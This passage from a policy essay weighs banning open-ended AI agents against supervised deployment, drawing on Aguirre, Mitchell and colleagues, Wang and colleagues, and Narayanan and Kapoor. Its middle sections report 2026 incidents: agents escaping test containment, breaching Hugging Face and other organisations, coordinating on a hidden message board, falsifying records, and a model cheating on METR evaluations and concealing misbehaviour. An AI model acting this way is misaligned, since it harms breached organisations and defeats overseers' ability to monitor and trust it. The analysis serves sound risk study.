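The firm also has to count everyone's losses, including those of people outside it. The owners of a limited company can't lose more than they invested, however much harm its agents do to other people. Because others bear any further losses, even a reckless agent can look to the owners like one of Taleb's options, with a capped loss and an open-ended gain.

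The ban version avoids this problem, but it also differs from Taleb's portfolio. It has no equivalent of the 90/10 split, because a prohibition is a rule and not a share of a budget. It protects something people already have, control over their own institutions. The bold end can also be very large, with tools in every office and hospital. In Taleb's portfolio the small size of the stake caps the loss, but here the limits on each tool have to cap it, so the ban version depends on how well it distinguishes tools from agents.

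### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre makes the most detailed attempt to draw that line. AGI usually stands for "artificial general intelligence", but he uses the letters for three separate properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. The examples below are his and include AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures; MuZero, which learns to play games; and two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the later o3.

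| Property | A system is strong in it if it can | Strong | Not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so | Self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | Do a wide range of tasks, including ones its makers didn't train it for, and learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars |
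| Intelligence | Match human experts at the tasks it does best, or across a broad range of tasks if it is a general system | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

Aguirre argues that the worst dangers come from combining all three properties, which at present only humans do. Systems with only one strong property are the easiest to manage, and his examples are an auction bot (autonomy) and a small language model (generality). Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and he expects managing them to take major effort. He compares a tool to a chainsaw and a system with all three properties to a pet tiger. A chainsaw can kill its user, so tools aren't automatically safe, but a chainsaw has no aims of its own.

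He would build these differences into licensing. For a system with one strong property, the developer would need no permission to train it, and the conditions for release would depend on the risk and the use. For a system with two, the developer would have to register with a national authority before training. Before release, the developer would need independent audits and a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm is below a permitted level. For a system with all three, the authority would have to approve a safety plan before training began. Before release, the developer would have to guarantee a limit on the risk and meet other requirements, including a kill switch that nobody can remove.

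He would also change who pays for harm. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, paying for damage even if nobody was careless. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability, under which a victim usually has to prove fault, by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it could guarantee control. This would narrow the gap between the owners' losses and everyone else's but couldn't close it, because no company could pay for damage that exceeded everything it owns.

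Aguirre's scheme is less like a barbell than his slogan about closing the gates suggests, because it has a regulated middle of systems with two strong properties. Even a system with all three could get a licence if the guarantees were good enough, and he would prohibit outright only systems that exceed his limits on computing power. He hopes liability will deter companies from building full AGI until they can make it trustworthy. In practice this is close to the reversed burden of proof in the 2014 paper by Taleb and his co-authors.

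Aguirre's danger zone is also smaller than the category of open-ended agents. An agent needs only autonomy and generality to be open-ended, but Aguirre also requires intelligence, so a clumsy personal assistant that acts by itself would qualify for lower liability. This is defensible if the concern is ruin, since a clumsy assistant is more likely to lose its user's savings than to escape everyone's control. But developers keep improving their models, and a software update could make the same assistant strong in all three properties without changing its permissions.

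### What counts as a guarantee

Aguirre sets two requirements for calling a powerful system a tool. People must be closely involved in what it does and make the important decisions themselves, and its makers must guarantee limits on what it does by itself. He uses "guarantee" to mean a numerical probability of something happening, plus a reason to believe the number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures, including the mean time between failures.

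A guarantee that sounds strict for one user can be too weak for a popular product, so the acceptable probability of failure depends on how many copies are running. If a system has a one-in-a-million chance per hour of exceeding its limits, a single copy would run for over a century, on average, before doing so. With 10,000 copies running around the clock, it would happen about every four days.

Such a number is much easier to find for some systems than for others. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. A developer who builds a system for one task can hold back some data with known answers, run the system on it and count the errors. Other people can repeat the test, and everyone knows what sort of inputs the system will receive. A general system has no single task to test, so evaluators measure broad abilities,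 which are often poor predictors of how it will do a particular job. Its behaviour can also change when someone retrains it slightly or words the instructions differently. A believable number is hardest to get for general systems, where Aguirre needs the strongest guarantees.

A barbell requires a worst case that doesn't depend on a model of the risk. Even a believable failure rate doesn't provide one, because a rate based on tests, like an average loss based on past returns, may leave out the rare failure that matters most. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, Aguirre puts more hope in mathematical proof. Engineers would build a program and prove that it has some property, for instance that a human can shut it down. They can already do this for short programs and simple properties, and he expects AI to extend the method to much larger ones.

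A proof would be better than a test record because it doesn't rely on anyone having seen the rare failure, but it covers only the property that the engineers chose to prove. A person who can always shut a system down still has to notice in time that something is wrong. For some tasks, a hard limit on what the system can spend is cruder and better. A shopping agent that can pay only with a $200 prepaid card can't spend more than $200, so nobody has to estimate the probability that it will.

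### Five levels of autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, look only at how much control people hand over, not at intelligence or generality. Their scale has five levels. For each level, the last column of this table adds an example of an online shop using a language model to handle a complaint.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide | Handling a complaint |
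|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything | Summarises the complaint for an employee |
| Router | Which of several paths the program takes | What happens on each path | Sends it to refunds or to technical support |
| Tool call | How to run a function, including the inputs | What the functions do | Looks up the customer's order |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | Checks the order, pays a refund and writes to the customer until the matter is settled |
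| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, once it is running | Writes its own program to change the refund system |

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to stop before the last of the five levels of autonomy, at which a system writes and runs its own code. Such a system may cause security breaches that its developers did not foresee. At the other four levels, developers control the code that the system can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy and think semi-autonomous systems balance benefit and risk better. Their proposal is the opposite of a barbell because it forbids one extreme and recommends much of the middle.

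To support the claim that risk grows with autonomy, they consider how giving up control affects 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They draw on product marketing, industry surveys, news reports and earlier research. Some benefits also grow with autonomy, including how much help a user gets. The reasoning is plausible, but they didn't measure how often systems at each level cause harm. The scale also leaves out what the system is connected to. The multi-step agent in the table would be at the same level whether it was paying $10 refunds or moving a company's entire cash reserve.

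### Should the law depend on the type of system?

Wang and colleagues are sceptical of laws that single out a technology. They think regulators should usually focus on what people use AI for and the consequences. One general model can write children's stories, screen job applicants and produce computer code. A rule about the model itself can't distinguish between these uses, so regulators fall back on things they can easily measure, such as the model's size or the computing used to build it. Such a rule can cover a harmless climate model but miss a cheap bot that spreads misinformation.

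Companies can also get around a rule that defines danger by technique. The European Union restricted crops genetically altered with recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals, which cause random genetic changes and can produce crops with similar commercial advantages. Wang and colleagues note that these crops may be as risky as the regulated ones, or riskier. Even if precaution about modified crops is justified, the law may have moved the risk instead of reducing it.

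A ban on agents could fail in a similar way. A company might split one agent into five programs that pass work to one another and register each as a tool. It might also add an approval button that employees press without reading. Aguirre himself worries about this, asking at what point a manager's role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead".

Wang and colleagues allow exceptions when rules about uses are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs. Nuclear safety is one of their examples, because the effects of a meltdown are too serious and lasting to deal with afterwards. They say catastrophic harm from general-purpose AI, including loss of control over advanced systems, may also call for rules in advance.

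They don't apply these conditions to a ban on open-ended agents, but it's fairly clear where people would disagree. If an agent could cause irreversible harm to everyone, fining its developer afterwards would be useless, so the condition about impracticality is easy to meet. The plausibility condition is harder to meet, because a critic who thinks that no agent could do such harm will reject the ban whatever they think about ruin. The condition about costs depends on how much people would give up by using only tools.

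Much of their criticism is also weaker if the law defines an agent by its permissions. The amount of computing behind a model is a poor guide to what the model will do. Whether a system may send money without approval is nearly a fact about its use, and the answer would stay the same if a developer switched to a different kind of model. A regulator who looked at the whole arrangement, including who approves what, would be harder to fool than one who inspected each program separately.

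### Seven hard cases

The three schemes classify the same systems differently. Aguirre himself places the protein predictor, the auction bot, the self-driving car and the passive general model. The other entries apply the published definitions to systems that the definitions' authors don't classify. The last column applies the distinction between bounded tools and open-ended agents.

| System | Strong properties (Aguirre) | Level (Mitchell and colleagues) | Type (Wang and colleagues) | Tool or agent? |
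|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Intelligence | Simple processor | Task-specific | Bounded tool |
| Auction bot | Autonomy | Tool call or multi-step agent | Task-specific | Bounded tool if it has a spending limit |
| Self-driving car | Autonomy, perhaps intelligence | Multi-step agent | Task-specific | Neither |
| General chat model that cannot act | Generality, often intelligence | Simple processor | General-purpose | Bounded tool |
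| Coding agent in an isolated environment | All three, unless the isolation counts as a guarantee | Fully autonomous agent, or one level lower | General-purpose | Bounded tool while the isolation holds and people check the code |
| Browser agent with a user's passwords | Autonomy and generality, perhaps intelligence | Multi-step agent | General-purpose | Open-ended agent if it runs long errands alone |
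| Research agent that runs for days | All three | Multi-step or fully autonomous agent | General-purpose | Open-ended agent |

Everyone can agree on the protein predictor. It takes in a sequence and returns a structure, and a scientist decides what to do next.

Coding agents are the hardest case for Mitchell and colleagues. Their table of levels puts any system that creates and runs new code at the top, which would include an agent that writes programs on a computer sealed off from everything else. But in the text they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which excludes that agent as long as the seal holds. Whether their ban covers an everyday programming aid therefore depends on which definition is used.

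The browser agent may come out a level lower, because it can work with a fixed set of functions such as clicking, typing and scrolling. Yet with a few clicks and the right passwords it can empty a bank account, delete years of email or impersonate its user. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent working through ordinary screens can do whatever its user can do, without setting off any alarms. But their scale still ranks a sealed coding agent above or level with a browser agent. A barbell strategy should rank the browser agent higher, because it could do far more damage.

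Whether a chat model counts as a bounded tool depends partly on how it is released. It can only produce text, but Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so, and he observes that developers can turn language models into agents by wrapping them in other software. A chat model can reasonably be called passive if a company runs it on its own servers and controls what people can connect to it. That description is harder to defend if anyone can download the model.

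The research agent's long running time is itself a danger. Aguirre points out that each step of a 20-step task must be about 97 percent reliable for the whole task to succeed half the time. If an agent takes 1,000 steps over a weekend and has a 99.9 percent chance of getting each one right, it has only a 37 percent chance of making no mistakes. Most mistakes would be harmless if the agent only read papers and wrote a summary. If it could also rent servers or order laboratory supplies, one early mistake could affect everything it did for the rest of the weekend.

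A self-driving car is neither a bounded tool nor an open-ended agent. It only drives, but it makes life-and-death decisions without human approval, and a bounded tool leaves important decisions to people. Aguirre would leave it under existing vehicle regulation, without stricter liability. This seems right as long as crashes stay local, which they wouldn't if a million cars shared a fault that appeared on the same day.

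### Where "narrow" and "bounded" come apart

The car shows that "narrow" and "bounded" mean different things. A system is narrow if it can do only a few kinds of task, and bounded if people have limited what it may do and kept the important decisions for themselves. The chat model is bounded even though it can do many kinds of task, while an auction bot with unlimited access to its owner's money is narrow but unbounded. When Yampolskiy contrasted narrow systems with general agents in Seoul, he varied both properties at once, so his contrast doesn't show which one makes the difference.

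A computer error from 1980 suggests that narrowness alone doesn't make a system safe. Mitchell and colleagues recall that American warning computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and the alarm ended only when people compared the different warning systems. Mitchell and colleagues cite this as a warning against handing control to autonomous systems, but the computers were very narrow, decided nothing, and would probably rank at the bottom of the scale that Mitchell and colleagues use. The danger came from what the computers were connected to, and the incident ended safely because people still had the final decision.

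The ban version should therefore use boundedness to decide which systems belong at the bold end. Wang and colleagues distinguish task-specific from general-purpose systems, but they don't offer this distinction as a measure of danger, and it wouldn't work as the test. It would group the harmless chat model with the research agent, and the protein predictor with an auction bot that has no spending limit.

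But boundedness doesn't guarantee a capped loss either, because limits on a system's actions don't limit what people do with its answers. Aguirre concedes this for an AI system with expert knowledge of virology. He thinks that even if the system were narrow and passive, it should probably face stricter rules than its properties alone would imply, because someone could use its answers to make a dangerous virus.

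## Whether supervised general agents are the fragile middle

Many agents fall between bounded tools and open-ended agents. A software company might let a general agent fix bugs, rent servers and answer customers, while an engineer approves every payment above $500 and reads the agent's log each evening. The engineer supervises the agent only in part, because it takes hundreds of steps a day that nobody checks beforehand. Aguirre would license some agents like it, and Mitchell and colleagues prefer partial autonomy to full autonomy. A barbell strategy would rule it out, which is harder to justify than ruling out an agent with no supervisor.

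The justification would be Taleb's case against medium-risk portfolios, with agents in place of securities:

1. General agents under partial supervision look moderately risky.
2. Nobody can measure their risk well.
3. The error could be large enough to hide a chance of ruin.
4. Nobody should hold a position that may hide a chance of ruin, however much it earns.

If all four premises are true, supervised general agents are the fragile middle and people should avoid them. Each premise needs its own test, because evidence that supports one may not support the others.

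### Why they look moderate

The engineer might estimate her agent's risk this way (the numbers are invented). The agent takes 1,000 steps a day, one step in 10,000 is a serious mistake, and she catches 95 percent of them in time. One serious mistake then gets past her about every 200 days. If such mistakes have cost $2,000 each so far, the company should expect to lose about $3,650 a year.

She may catch fewer mistakes than she thinks. If she catches only half, the expected loss rises tenfold to $36,500, which many companies could still afford. The $2,000 is the weakest number in the estimate because it is an average over past mistakes, so it leaves out any mistake much larger than those. She is in the same position as the investor whose adviser rated a portfolio "medium risk" based on some calm years, and the first premise is easy to accept.

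### A score that depends on how testers treat cheating

In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do software work. METR uses the 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines as the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that take a person two hours.

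METR (2026) found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
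| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

Neither row is clearly the right one for judging risk. Counting a cheat as a failure measures what the model can do within the rules, but a supervisor also needs to know what it can do outside them. Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with ability it may not have, since finding the hidden answer to a 300-hour task doesn't show that it can do 300 hours of work.

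METR still concluded, from other test scores that OpenAI shared and from the long-term trend, that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. So the second premise is true in a limited form, since the purpose-built measurement failed and METR fell back on extrapolation. Extrapolation works while progress is smooth, but it would miss a sudden departure from the trend. A time horizon also measures only ability. The chance that an agent will cause serious harm depends on its behaviour and on what it can access as well, and nobody has a comparable scale for those.

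Good behaviour is hard to interpret too. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had obvious bad tendencies, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour. This partly reassured METR, because OpenAI had noticed and reported them and so would probably notice worse ones. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since training might have taught them to avoid detection. If 90 percent of well-behaved models would pass some test, and so would 90 percent of models that conceal their faults, a pass would not help the tester tell them apart.

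METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The incidents of 2026

Supervisors can also misjudge the barriers around an agent. The largest known case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, where Mitchell and colleagues work. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

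*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The three found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. At least 7 percent of the transcripts also contained records that agents had deliberately falsified, although all the examples the investigators saw were small tests.

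Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, puts the number of affected runs at six. Two of the three organisations had not noticed, according to Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026).

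The third case happened at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm. It stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

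More reports followed in the autumn. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) covered an agent that got into a government statistics site, with no sign that it had reached patient records. Carlson's *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (2026) mentions that training or testing also led to access to a research organisation's non-public data and changes to another party's database. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that by 30 October the security company Manifold had counted 59 publicly reported incidents since July 2025 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend.

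In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reported that the AI company Perplexity had blocked an agent seeking its cloud credentials, and that related attacks had obtained credentials at two other companies. If criminals deployed that agent, this was misuse and is not evidence about failed supervision.

### What the incidents show about containment

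Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, while AISI's ten out of 122 are about one in twelve. Anthropic counted only successful access to real organisations, while AISI also counted failed attempts. AISI had given its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic's total includes any run in which a model could have reached the internet. Nobody could have predicted one rate from the other, and a company that deploys an agent in its accounts department can't safely use either to estimate its own risk.

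The tests were also unlike ordinary use, because the agents' task was to hack something, often with the usual safeguards off. OpenAI claims in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The outside investigators didn't check this claim because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the agreed scope (Greenblatt, 2026). AISI knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

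On the other hand, these organisations know more about containing agents than almost any company that will use one. AISI admits that it judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. This supports the first two premises, because a position that experts thought moderate had become riskier while their estimate stayed the same.

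### From local harm to ruin

Failed containment isn't enough to support the third premise, because every known harm in these incidents was local and survivable. Hugging Face continued to operate, AISI's agents failed in their most serious attempts, and companies can replace stolen credentials. These incidents were like bridge collapses, which Taleb and colleagues use as an example of local harm. Fifty-nine such incidents show that agents sometimes exceed their limits, but not that any agent could do irreversible harm to everyone.

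The Hugging Face attack does support one step of the argument about ruin, that agents' failures may not be independent. If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 1 percent chance of joining the attack, about 12 would have joined, and the chance of even 50 joining would have been negligible. About 700 joined, because messages from some agents affected what others did. Multiplying the risk of one agent by the number of agents therefore gives a poor estimate of how bad the worst day could be. In Taleb's account of the 2008 crash, this kind of interdependence makes extreme outcomes more likely.

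Losses can be fat-tailed and still fall well short of ruin. In June METR thought that the models' limited ability did more than their good behaviour to limit the risk of catastrophic loss of control. On that view, the danger of ruin from agents in mid-2026 was low mainly because they couldn't cause it, and only partly because they were supervised. The third premise is then a forecast about more capable agents, and the incidents are only indirect evidence for or against it.

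AISI's own assessment credits human review and ordinary security practice with stopping the worst outcomes, but says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The same near miss can be read as reassuring, because the last barrier held, or as worrying, because the earlier ones failed. The size of the remaining risk depends on whether the barriers can fail together. Three independent barriers that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in a thousand. If one skill, such as deceiving people, is enough to get past all three, they may fail together one time in ten.

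Partially supervised agents also have very different worst cases. If the software company's agent can only pay refunds from a prepaid card, the worst outcome is a local loss that ordinary risk management can handle. If it can push updates to software that runs in thousands of hospitals, a single bad update could spread before anyone noticed. Taleb's objection to the middle fits the second agent much better than the first. The difference depends on what an agent could reach if it tried, and its permissions on paper are a poor guide to that, since nobody had given OpenAI's agents permission to enter Hugging Face.

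### The case for gradual deployment

The opposing view is that supervised agents are what people should use, because small failures teach them how to prevent large ones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and people to remain in control of it.

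Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the second premise. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents because there have been many similar accidents, and poker players can calculate odds because they know the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither similar past cases nor a known set of outcomes, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published probabilities as personal judgements without much foundation. Taleb would agree, but would conclude that people should stay away from the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of such numbers, and should prefer policies that help whichever forecast turns out to be right.

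Their reply to the third premise is that a system has to perform reliably where less is at stake before a company lets it make consequential decisions. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best real example is self-driving cars. Developers let the cars drive in slightly harder conditions, collected data, improved the technology and repeated the process for over two decades. Companies that took more risks did worse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was one of the reasons. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more careful competitor Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. A car with a safety driver is a supervised agent. If regulators had banned everything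 between cruise control and a perfect driverless car, developers would have had little chance to learn how to build a driverless car.

For the dangers that remain, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm wherever it comes from. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden market crash in 2010, regulators kept it legal but introduced new circuit breakers that pause trading. Other measures include early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, and AI tools that help defenders find weaknesses in their own software. The alternative is nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI in few hands. They think this would leave many users dependent on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all.

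*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a later essay for the same institute, adds that a society relying on restriction would be badly prepared if the restriction failed. It acknowledges that the transition may not be easy. Teenagers could bring down major websites when computer worms first appeared, and the essay predicts that AI will put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. But it is mainly about people who misuse AI, so it gives less guidance on agents that exceed their instructions.

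Much of what happened in 2026 fits their account. Most of the known failures occurred in testing or training. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found an accident of its own. OpenAI has since strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its agents and delayed some training, and AISI is adding tighter network controls and live monitoring. Taleb himself praises tinkering because it lets people learn from failures like these. His fourth premise also looks weaker here than in finance. An investor who avoids medium-risk shares gives up some income, but a society that avoids supervised agents also gives up practice at controlling them.

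The incidents are harder to reconcile with the idea that agents earn access by proving reliable, which depends on people deciding what a system can reach. OpenAI's agents got into systems that nobody had given them access to, before they had passed any test of reliability. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better defences at Hugging Face would have stopped the attack, which is a fair argument for resilience. But safety would then depend on improving defences ahead of the agents, rather than on withholding access until agents prove reliable.

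They also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers once gave a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. But people who run powerful agents to find out whether they are dangerous take some of the risk they are trying to measure, whereas astronomers can measure an asteroid without bringing it closer. A sealed test would avoid this only if the seal held, and at OpenAI it failed.

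Slow progress so far also doesn't guarantee slow progress later. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It still accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, because a country facing an abnormal technology can't risk slowing its own defences.

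### Whether learning can keep up

The two sides mostly disagree about how the hazard of ruin will change over time. Suppose, for illustration, that supervised agents start with a hazard of 2 percent per period. If the hazard never changes, the chance of surviving 50 periods is about 36 percent. If people learn enough to cut it by a fifth each period, the chance is about 90 percent.

Agents also become more capable, which may raise the hazard again. The next table keeps the starting hazard at 2 percent and the reduction from learning at one-fifth, then adds different effects of rising capability.

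| Increase in hazard per period from capability | Net change in hazard per period | Survival after 50 periods |
|---|---|---|
| None | −20% | 90% |
| 10% | −12% | 85% |
| 25% | No change | 36% |
| 30% | +4% | 4% |

People learn equally fast in the second and fourth rows. The rows differ by 20 percentage points in how much capability adds to the danger each period, which is enough to turn a fairly safe policy into an almost certain disaster. Two people who disagreed about which row is right couldn't settle it by pointing to a few periods of survival, because the chance of surviving the first period is about 98 percent in both.

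Even in the favourable case in the first row, the chance of ruin is roughly 10 percent, and almost nine-tenths of that risk falls in the first ten periods, before most of the learning has happened. If the hazard started at 0.2 percent and fell at the same rate, the chance of ruin would be about 1 percent. So gradual deployment is much easier to defend if people begin while agents are too weak to cause ruin. METR's view of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that agents were still that weak in June 2026, which is a good argument for learning now.

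The case for learning from failures is good only if the lessons carry over to stronger agents. A safety driver who has learned to correct a clumsy car may be no help with one that reacts faster than she can. Stronger agents may also hide the faults people have learned to look for, a possibility METR raised. One of the outside investigators writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. That is a personal opinion, but the case does assume that failures will stay visible and survivable.

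### What evidence would help

Incident counts alone can't show whether the hazard is growing or shrinking. If incidents double while the use of agents triples, the rate has fallen by a third, and Manifold reports 59 cases but no figure for use. Disclosure dates are also misleading, because Manifold found a median of 70 days between an agent's first harmful action and the company's disclosure. An incident made public in September may predate repairs the company made in August.

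A better test would give successive models the same tasks and permissions and count unsanctioned actions per run. AISI's figures are a start: nine of its 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 included such actions, as did one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. These numbers are less informative than they look, because most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity and later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind.

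OpenAI has some evidence that training can raise the risk. Complicated forms of cheating and unauthorised communication became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI also found that apparently impossible tasks were one cause, which it may be able to remove. None of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that can safely give up on an impossible task might cause much less trouble. AISI found a similar problem in its own tasks, some of which appeared impossible because of faulty instructions, but some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions.

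How long people take to notice a problem would be another useful measure. An OpenAI team saw signs of the message board and of forbidden internet access in late May, but the company didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, which wiped the message board, but by 8 July agents had created another. The company had repaired the system without understanding what its agents were doing with it. If people are learning from incidents fast enough, they should notice later problems sooner and fix the causes so that they don't return.

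Outsiders can rarely check the second part. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in only 24 percent of the incidents that Manifold examined. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably deal with it. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, and the developer may have trained another model by then.

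A fall in observed misbehaviour could mean that models were behaving better or that they were hiding misbehaviour better. METR says testers can't tell which from a conventional evaluation before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. To prove its agents were getting safer, a company would therefore have to show outsiders how it trained them, including which faults it had trained away and how it knew they were gone.

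## What bounded tools can deliver and how badly they can fail

Under the version of the barbell that bans open-ended agents, a society would have to make do with what bounded tools can achieve. If they achieve little without agents, society loses much of what AI could offer. If the tools can themselves cause ruin, banning agents doesn't rule it out. And even if the tools are useful and safe, people will go on dying of diseases that more advanced AI might have cured.

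### The claim for tools

In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre argues that people would lose surprisingly little by sticking to bounded tools, because they have barely begun to use the AI they already have. Some of the most capable systems are narrow and need little computing. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4. Medicine already has biologists and chemists, so he would rather give them better instruments than build a server farm of digital geniuses. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that even if developers stopped building larger language models, the existing ones could support 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth".

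Webb's remark is an opinion about the size of models, which a ban on open-ended agents wouldn't by itself limit. He could be right about growth even if much of it came from agents.

The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* (2025) describes how a society built on tools might look by 2035. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote two scenarios for the institute after interviewing researchers and other specialists. In their Tool AI scenario, people scale up advanced, controllable systems that speed up research but leave judgement to humans. Petrini and Erkers still expect disruption in this scenario. National and regional funds would own shares in AI infrastructure, fleets of robots and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens.

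The scenario is weak evidence for Aguirre's claim. The Foresight Institute says the scenario isn't a prediction or an endorsement, and Aguirre was one of the 13 people who contributed to it. Nearly every expert interviewed preferred a future of this kind, at least for the near term, but people can prefer tools without wanting to ban agents. A commenter on the institute's announcement reported that only one of 39 people in his own survey had voted for a ban on agents. His question implied a permanent ban, though, and a project member replied that most interviewees had seen Tool AI as an interim solution.

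### Breast screening in Sweden

The evidence is better for particular tools. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials.

The largest result comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI support and 52,872 to the usual reading by two radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The software scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or less, two read those that scored 10, and the software also supported their decisions.

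| Result | AI support | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44 percent less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

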